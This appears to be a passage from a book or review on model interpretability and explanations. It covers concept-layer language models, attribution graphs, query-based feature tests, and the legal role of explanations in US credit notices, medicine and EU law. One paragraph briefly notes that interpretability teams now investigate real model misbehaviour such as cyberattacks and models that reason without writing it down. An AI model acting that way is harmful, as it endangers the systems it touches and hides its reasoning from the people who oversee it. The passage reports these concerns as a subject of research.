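Curves are little help with a language model, whose input is a passage of text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by the company Guide Labs to build a readable structure into such a model during training. The model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and produces text by filling in hidden tokens, which are words or parts of words.

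Just before the output, the model represents its current state as a sum of contributions from concepts that people can name, plus a remainder that those concepts do not cover. The score for each possible token is a weighted sum of the numbers in that state, so it splits exactly into one share for each concept and one for the remainder. These shares satisfy completeness because the model computes the score by adding them up.

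No existing list of concepts was large enough for this, so Guide Labs built one with more than 33,000 and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. The company trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. Its average benchmark performance came within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

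That comparison does not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also received different amounts of training. Madsen and colleagues ran a better test by training smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. As scale increased, the models' predictions relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder. The layer accounts for 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B.

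Training on hidden tokens also makes tests of faithfulness more reliable, because hiding a word from Steerling-8B gives it the kind of input it received throughout training.

But the exact sum covers only the last step. Before the concept layer, the main part of the network computes how strongly each concept applies to a text. If the concept "financial risk" contributes heavily to an answer, the sum shows how much it contributed but not how the network computed the concept's strength. In an additive model like the one for pneumonia, people can read every step from the recorded facts to the score.

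### Putting the question to the model

Another option is to leave the model as it is and run it on the cases that matter, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. In their experiments, they ran the model on 20 altered copies of a case for each feature to find out whether raising that feature would increase the score, so testing ten features took 200 runs. At their settings, computing SHAP values for one case in a table took roughly 50,000 runs, and the values predicted the answers little better than guessing.

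In a study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. They could have tested this directly by recalculating the results without the rule.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer a test, with a guarantee, for whether a feature matters at all. With the applicant's current score set to zero, the test checks whether raising one feature by up to δ could lift the score by at least ε. It assumes that the score never changes by more than L per unit of change in the feature. The test picks n values at random from the feature's range, runs the model on each and reports an effect if any score is above zero.

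If the score never rises, the test never reports an effect, so its specificity is 1. If the score reaches ε somewhere, it can't fall back to zero within a distance of ε/L on either side. Every score in that interval, which is 2ε/L wide, is above zero. Each random value has a chance of 2ε/(Lδ) of landing in the interval, so

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that chance is 0.4, so five queries give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

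The formula holds only if the whole interval lies inside the range. If the score is highest at the top of the range, half the interval falls outside, so the chance per query drops to 0.2 and five queries find the effect only 67% of the time. Evenly spaced queries avoid this problem. If we divide the range into three equal parts and query the middle of each, every point is within 0.0084 of a query. A score that reaches 0.01 anywhere must then be above zero at one of the three queries, so the test is certain to find the effect.

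### Why more features cost so much more

Suppose we want to know whether any joint change to ten features could raise the score, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark. A random query must now land close enough to the peak on all ten features at once. If the chance is 0.4 for each, the chance for all ten is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues say that roughly 20,000 queries give a sensitivity of over 90%, but their formula gives 88% for that number and requires about 22,000 queries for 90%.

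The error at the edge of the range also grows, because the peak can lie at the edge for every feature. The table shows how many queries each approach needs.

| Features changed together | Random queries for 90% sensitivity, by the published formula | Random queries for 90%, if the peak is at the top of every range | Evenly spaced queries for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 | 9 |
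| 5 | 224 | About 7,200 | 243 |
| 10 | About 22,000 | About 22 million | 59,049 |

The third column describes a score that rises only when all the features are near the top of their ranges, much like the strict lender's, so it does not require a strange model. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the number of queries needed grows exponentially however cleverly the queries are chosen. With ten features and the same settings, any method that never raises a false alarm needs at least 922 queries to reach 90% sensitivity.

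Testing ten features separately would take only 30 evenly spaced queries, but it can miss effects that appear only when several features change together. For the strict lender's applicant with neither feature, both would seem irrelevant if tested separately.

Estimating how often something happens takes much less work than determining whether it ever happens. For estimating frequency, a sample of 1,000 random joint changes is as informative as the auditor's 1,000 random applicants were, whether there are ten features or ten thousand. The sample cannot rule out a rare exception, but a user can accept that for many purposes.

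The query test's guarantee also depends on knowing L. No value of L works for decision trees, because their scores jump, and for a large neural network, a limit that is certain to hold may be too high to be useful. The assumption still makes a real difference to the query test, but the impossibility theorem applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients even with it.

More basically, someone has to think of a test before running it. Flipping the asthma entry in patients' records would have exposed the problem in the pneumonia network within minutes, but only if a doctor had already suspected that the network was mishandling asthma. A readable model lets people notice patterns they were not looking for. Testing also requires permission to run the model, which outsiders often lack.

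### Tracing one answer through a language model

Researchers with access to a network's internals can study more than its inputs and outputs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the AI company Anthropic developed for language models. In these models, attention layers move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers process it at each position. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret.

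The method therefore trains a second set of units to imitate the MLP layers. These units, called "features", are patterns inside the network, not parts of the input. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. In a test that left out the easiest prompts, an 18-layer model with these units in place of its MLP layers agreed with the original model on the most likely next token half the time.

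To study one prompt, the researchers make this version match the original exactly. They fix the attention patterns at the original model's values and add an error term wherever the units fail to reproduce a layer's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a later study of planning in language models, points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms change with the input.

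The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how active units influence one another and the output. The influence of unit s on unit t is

as × wst,

where as is how active s is and wst is the weight of the connection between them. The influences on a unit add up to its total input, so the graph satisfies a form of completeness at every unit. The error terms guarantee this, because each equals whatever the readable units leave over.

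The companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, units for Dallas activate units for Texas, which combine with units for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas units' patterns in the original model's internal activity and added those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than an attribution that satisfies completeness, because an experiment on the model confirmed the graph's prediction.

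The results of such experiments do not always match the graphs so well. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one unit's influence on another in the graph and the actual effect of switching the first unit off. When they changed the activity in one layer, the two versions of the model responded similarly in the next layer, but the differences grew in later layers.

### How much of the computation a graph covers

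An attribution graph's "completeness score" measures what fraction of the influence on each node comes from anything other than error terms, averaged with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output (*Cross-Layer TopK*, 2026). A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the fraction of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through any error term. The completeness score is unrelated to the kind of completeness in which shares add up to an output.

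The best method in *Cross-Layer TopK* had an average completeness score of 0.90 over 100 prompts, but a replacement score of only 0.62. Small gaps accumulate along a path. If 90% of the influence at each step came from readable parts, only 59% of the influence would have passed through readable parts alone after five steps.

A graph could also score well on both measures without explaining why the attention layers moved information where they did, since the method takes attention patterns as given. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to units that respond to text after "(B)", but it did not explain the most interesting step, which is how the model picked out 1945 as the right year.

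Readers also see only part of each graph. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then group the remaining nodes by hand. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and warn that the selection is biased towards what their tools can detect.

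### From single prompts to the whole model

Attribution graphs have one advantage over LIME coefficients or SHAP values for understanding the whole model. The same units can appear in many graphs, and part of the connection between two units is a fixed weight, which researchers can calculate for the whole model without looking at any prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found many of the weights hard to interpret. Because millions of units share the same channels, two units can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the weight never affects an answer. The researchers reduced the problem by multiplying each weight by a measure of how strongly the two units are active together on real text. More of the strongest connections then made sense. But the adjustment can make a tiny weight look important, and it can hide cases where one unit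 matters because it keeps another inactive.

The approach worked best for adding two numbers below 100. The researchers could run all 10,000 possible sums and map exactly when each unit was active, much as the four rows of the loan table cover every applicant. Most connections among the relevant units were interpretable. For example, a unit for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 promotes answers that end in 5. When they relied only on samples of text, they had mislabelled some of these units, and they expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects such as refusals.

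There is no complete table for ordinary language, and the same behaviour may involve different units in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and found no unit active for all twelve. Someone comparing the graphs might conclude that the model uses twelve different mechanisms, or might group similar units and assume that they do the same job. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the overlap they find between prompts as a minimum.

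Ameisen and colleagues want "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid", but say that their graphs are valid only locally. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which divides up a model's weights instead of its activity, reports that its measures of influence also depend on the prompt, and that global measures would require a better account of how the components interact non-linearly.

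Later work has made it easier to collect and compare graphs. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the units, which people had done by hand. The groups included the intermediate step for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. They then annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text automatically and had a language model pick out interesting ones for people to read. Like SP-LIME, this helps people decide where to look, but it does not combine the graphs into a description of the model.

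*Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for locating facts in attribution graphs, pools the graphs for different wordings of the same fact. It discards units that respond in opposite directions to different wordings and ranks the rest in two ways. Suppose one unit scores 1 on each of two wordings, while another scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second. Both average 1, but the "breadth" ranking gives them 1 and 0.5, favouring the unit that recurs, while the "peak" ranking gives them 1 and about 1.4, favouring the unit with the higher single score. Pooling can show which units matter for a fact across different wordings, but a model's behaviour involves a huge number of facts.

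Two of the main research groups have since moved away from trying to decompose whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but that its priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. The reasons include a growing need to investigate actual misbehaviour, such as cyberattacks on real systems, and concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

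This does not show that a complete account is impossible, since both teams also had more urgent work to do. Some of that work suits local methods better. For example, an investigator who wants to know why a model took one harmful action may need only a faithful account of that action.

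## What credit, medicine and the law need from an explanation

People who are denied a loan usually want to know about their own case. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, requires a lender that turns someone down to send an adverse action notice with its principal reasons. Each notice covers one decision, so these notices are the most natural use for local explanations. Doctors, courts and auditors often have questions that go beyond a single case.

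### What a US credit notice has to contain

Regulation B, which implements the Act, and *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), set fairly relaxed rules on the form of a notice. A lender has 30 days to respond to a complete application. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

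The commentary is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness, as with the age of a car. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy. Listing the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score is not enough, because the notice has to explain the lender's decision.

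These rules count against one version of SHAP. Suppose again that everyone with a clean record holds a store card and nobody else does. The refused applicant with a steady income and a blemished record has a score of 0, which is 1/4 below the average.

| Version of SHAP | Steady income | Blemished record | No store card | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +1/8 | −3/8 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Conditional | +1/12 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/4 |

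Both versions satisfy completeness. But if a lender used conditional SHAP and listed every factor with a negative share, it would name the store card, which the commentary does not allow because the lender's model never scores the card.

### Scorecards, where attribution works

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and name the factors with the largest shortfalls. It can also make the same comparison with the average among all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if it produces substantially similar results to either of these.

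On a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up, both methods amount to ranking interventional SHAP values, since each shortfall is a SHAP value with its sign reversed. The methods differ only in the group whose average they use. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
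|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Repayment record | 22 | 30 | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| Length of residence | 8 | 10 | 2 | 17 | 9 |
| Total | 45 | 60 | 15 | 70 | 25 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name the repayment record and income under the first method, but income and length of residence under the second. Both notices are lawful, and both sets of shortfalls add up to the right total.

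Credit decisions are the best case for complete, local attributions. The applicant needs the lender to correctly name the factors that lowered this applicant's score the most, and on a scorecard the attribution identifies those factors once someone has chosen the comparison group. SHAP values can be uninformative about other people, but that hardly matters here because the applicant does not have to predict anyone else's score.

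The two official methods, however, assume that each factor has its own score, which isn't true in a model with interactions. The strict lender gives no points for a steady income by itself, because the income's value depends on the repayment record. Lenders that use more complex models therefore need another way to rank their reasons.

### A bank's procedure for ranking reasons

Nair and other researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed one, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues use it as their main case study. The procedure first groups related features into factors that an applicant could recognise as reasons. For example, several measures of credit history might become one factor. It then calculates each factor's Shapley value, using an approved applicant's profile as the baseline.

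The score is the log-odds of default, so a positive contribution counts against the applicant. The factors with the largest contributions go into the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, a particular faithfulness test gives this same ranking. The test switches groups of factors back to their reference values and records how far the score falls. A notice does well if groups containing more of the factors it names tend to produce larger falls. Anyone defending the bank's procedure must therefore defend the test's choice of reference profile and the weight it gives each group of factors.

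They find good support for a reference close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, and the first official method also uses applicants who only just passed. Congress also wanted notices to teach people where they fell short, which is easier if they are compared with the standard they had to meet. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers' illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for each predictor.

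Using a reference profile that scores well above the pass mark can change the reasons given to the applicant. If the favourable profile in the scorecard example had 35 points for income, 32 for the repayment record and 20 for length of residence, the applicant's shortfalls would be 20, 10 and 12. Length of residence would then be the second reason, although applicants at the pass mark had only two more points for it than this applicant. The law does not require a nearby reference, though, since the second official method compares the applicant with all applicants.

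How to treat interactions is harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
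| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 13.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Suppose the applicant's log-odds were 3.5 above the cut-off. Correcting either named factor alone would not lead to approval, but correcting the credit history or the utilisation would. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

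Ranking by single corrections has the same problems as removing one feature at a time in the loan model. It counts the joint effect of 4 twice, and it would give no weight to either of two bad factors if each alone was enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice conflict here, and that the regulation has no rule for dividing a joint effect.

A longer notice would often avoid the difficulty. If it listed four reasons, the applicant in the example would hear about all four factors, whatever their order. The ranking matters most when a model has many factors and several of them interact.

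Applicants still would not know from a longer notice what they had to change. Suppose an applicant has neither a steady income nor a clean record, and the reference is someone with both. The strict lender, which requires both, and the lenient lender, which requires only one, would each attribute half of the refusal to income and half to the record, so their notices would be identical. Regulation B does not require a lender to explain whether changing one would be enough, so both notices could comply with the law while omitting the fact most useful to the applicant.

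### The federal rules in late 2026

The duty to give reasons still stands, but the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on applying it to AI. The Bureau had issued two circulars, in 2022 and 2023. The second advised that a lender using a complex model could not simply pick reasons from the checklist in the official sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The Bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

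Guidance of this kind only interprets the law. Shanklin and colleagues point out that withdrawing the guidance did not change the statute or the official commentary on notices, including the requirement that reasons be accurate.

A larger change followed on 22 April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a new rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns adverse action notices. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (GAO, 2026), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, gives 21 July 2026 as the date the rule took effect. On 29 October two organisations sued to overturn all three changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

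The effects test covered lending policies that harmed a protected group without a legitimate business reason, even if the lender applied the same policy to everyone. Notices cannot show whether a model fails this test, because the test concerns the whole model. Accurate notices might tell each of 1,000 refused applicants that their length of residence was too short, but nobody could work out from them whether the model refused one group more often than another, or whether a fairer model would have predicted default equally well.

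Congress did expect lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions in notices. Shanklin and colleagues note that this requirement mainly deters lenders from deliberately using a characteristic such as race, which Regulation B still prohibits. It does not deter a lender who can give a harmless reason instead of the real one, so here too the notice has to be faithful to the model.

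### Which rules a cancer trial could drop

Medical researchers have also used Shapley values to answer questions about a whole system. Cancer trials exclude many patients through eligibility rules, such as limits on blood-test results, and researchers want to know which rules they could relax. In a 2021 study in *Nature*, Liu and colleagues used a tool called Trial Pathfinder and health records to simulate completed lung-cancer trials under different sets of rules. They measured each result as a hazard ratio, which compares the death rate with and without the treatment. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

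Here the players in Shapley's game are the eligibility rules and the payoff is the hazard ratio, as *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment in clinical trials* explains. The study concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this conclusion as a real example of the mistake they use their theorem to warn against.

Two invented rules are enough to show the problem.

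| Rules in force | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Age limit only | 0.75 |
| Blood-test limit only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.75 |

The age limit lowers the ratio by 0.05 if it is added first and raises it by 0.05 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0. The blood-test limit's value is −0.05, and the two values correctly add up to the change from 0.80 to 0.75. Yet dropping the age limit from a trial that uses both rules would improve the ratio from 0.75 to 0.70. The theorem does not cover yes/no rules like these, but averaging over combinations causes the same kind of error.

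The criticism does less damage to the study's main finding. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that broader rules chosen from the data roughly doubled the number of eligible patients in the simulated trials and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. (The review of recruitment says the hazard ratio rose, but Liu and colleagues reported a decrease.) The Shapley values helped to suggest which rules to relax, but the finding comes from simulating trials with the new rules, so it doesn't depend on what a Shapley value near zero means.

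### Explanations at the bedside

A doctor who has a model's prediction for a patient has to decide whether to act on it. Although the decision concerns one patient, much of what the doctor needs to know concerns how the model behaves across many patients, including how often it is right about patients like this one and whether it fails in some recognisable group.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made this argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). One of their examples is a heat map for a chest X-ray that a model has classified as showing pneumonia. The map highlights an area of the lung but does not show whether the model responded to cloudiness in the lung, the outline of the heart or a texture that no radiologist would consider. Doctors are likely to assume that the model relied on what they would have looked for. Ghassemi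 and colleagues recommend thorough testing on varied groups of patients as a better basis for trust, and consider explanations more useful to developers and auditors.

Completeness would not remove this difficulty, because a correct total shows only how much of the score the method assigned to the highlighted area.

Reviews of the medical literature raise similar concerns. *To explain or not to explain?*, on clinical decision support, cites experimental evidence that explanations may not make people more likely to follow a model and may make its errors harder to notice. It also warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* finds that post-hoc methods have had too little clinical validation and are often unstable, so they are a poor way to restore confidence in a model that has been given unfamiliar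 data.

A randomized experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), measured the effect. In it, 457 US hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with a model's predictions, and half of the clinicians also saw heat maps explaining those predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for example by making one too likely to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without a model's predictions, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

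| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, predictions only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanations | −9.1 |

A faithful explanation should be most valuable when the model is wrong for a bad reason, because the doctor could then see the reason and ignore the prediction. In the study, however, biased models lowered accuracy by about 11 points, and explanations recovered only about 2 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a moderate benefit, the participants judged written cases online rather than treating patients, and the explanations were heat maps, not SHAP values. Still, attributions that summed correctly to the model's output would probably not have helped people who did not recognise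 the bias from the heat map.

The result looks different from that of the experiment with wolves and huskies, in which most of the students noticed that the classifier relied on snow. But those students were judging the classifier from ten predictions shown together, whereas a clinician has to judge one patient at a time. Someone looking for faults across many explanations can more easily notice a pattern, which fits Ghassemi and colleagues' view that explanations are more useful to developers and auditors.

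### What European law requires

European data-protection law comes closer than US credit law to requiring an account of how the model works. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this phrase required.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had found that she was not creditworthy enough. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person in her position is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex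 formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have led to a different result. Complete attributions are weakest on this question. The strict and lenient lenders have the same Shapley values for the applicant with neither feature, but they would owe her different answers, so a company that had only those values could not give the right one. It could easily get the answer by rerunning the model with her data changed.

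The Court offered this as one possibility and did not require it in every case, so a company might still use attributions as part of its explanation. But the explanation also has to help people exercise their right to contest an automated decision, and a list of numbers that add up to the score does not obviously do that. A points-based scorecard would make compliance much simpler, because the lender could show the applicant the points for each answer and the pass mark.

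The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, creates a separate right to an explanation (Article 86). It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. That person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that are not fully automated, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

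A SHAP explanation might help with "the main elements of the decision", much as it can supply reasons for a US notice, but no attribution of the score shows the system's role in the decision. If a loan officer approves 99% of what the model recommends, that is probably the most important fact about its role.

### Contesting a decision

The simplest way to challenge a refusal is to show that the lender had the facts wrong, and a short list of reasons can be enough for that. An applicant whose file contains somebody else's default can correct it after reading the words "repayment record", without knowing anything about the model. This substantial benefit is a fair reply to critics who dismiss local explanations because they do not reveal the whole model. But it depends on the notice naming the factor that contains the error, which the bank's procedure would not have done for the applicant with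 the wrong utilisation figure.

Other challenges need information that a set of shares for one score doesn't provide. An applicant might accept the facts but argue that the model gives too much weight to a change of address, or that it would have approved a similar person from another group. To support the first argument, the applicant has to know what the model does when only the address changes. The second requires a comparison with other people.

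Bordt, Finck and colleagues examined this situation in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They call a context adversarial when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests, as a lender and a refused applicant may. Shanklin and colleagues cite this work for the point that ambiguity lets a provider select explanations that are difficult to contest. This would take little dishonesty in the scorecard example, where the lender could name either the repayment record or length of residence alongside income, depending on the comparison group, and defend either choice with correct arithmetic. An applicant who objected to the notice could not show that it was false.

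Günther and colleagues report a similar conclusion from a 2026 paper by Freiesleben and colleagues, which shows that post-hoc explanations are not enough to contest an algorithmic decision. They accept that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem for someone exploring data or debugging code. A developer who follows a misleading clue can run another test, but an applicant usually has only the explanation.

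### What an auditor would need to see

A company controls both its model and how it produces explanations, so it can bias the explanations in its own favour. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a firm that screens job applications and wants to appear fair. If it published its model, anyone could check its explanations, but firms that regard their models as intellectual property would resist. Applicants who pooled their explanations might never collect enough cases to test them.

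Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg would therefore give an independent auditor access to the full model, or even to its training data. The Court of Justice provided for something similar in C-203/22. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

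| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Did the notice name only factors that the model scores? | A list of the model's inputs |
| Would correcting one entry have changed this decision? | Permission to run the model on an altered application |
| Did the lender rank its reasons by the method it claims to use? | Permission to run the model, the reference profile and the grouping of factors |
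| Does the model refuse one group more often than another? | Decisions for a representative sample of applicants, and their groups |
| Did the model learn a pattern from faulty records? | The training data, and someone who knows how the lender collected it |

The first three questions concern one decision, and an auditor can answer them without understanding the whole model. Checking a correction takes a single run of the model. Recomputing the bank's Shapley contributions exactly for ten factors takes 1,024 runs, one for each combination of the applicant's values and the reference values, which is trivial for a computer. An auditor who can make these runs can therefore confirm that a notice is accurate by the lender's chosen method, even though the applicant cannot.

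The last two concern the model or its history, and even answering the first three correctly every time would not answer them. A lender could send accurate notices to every refused applicant while its model systematically disadvantaged people in one district, for example because old records from that district contained more errors. The sample of decisions would show the difference in approval rates, but finding the cause would require access to the records.

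Someone also needs the authority to demand this access and the willingness to use it. When the Bureau withdrew its circulars in 2025, it also announced in the Federal Register notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what the statute requires, and pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, the banking regulators and the states have overlapping powers. For now, an American applicant who doubts the reasons a lender gives depends largely on one of them deciding to investigate.
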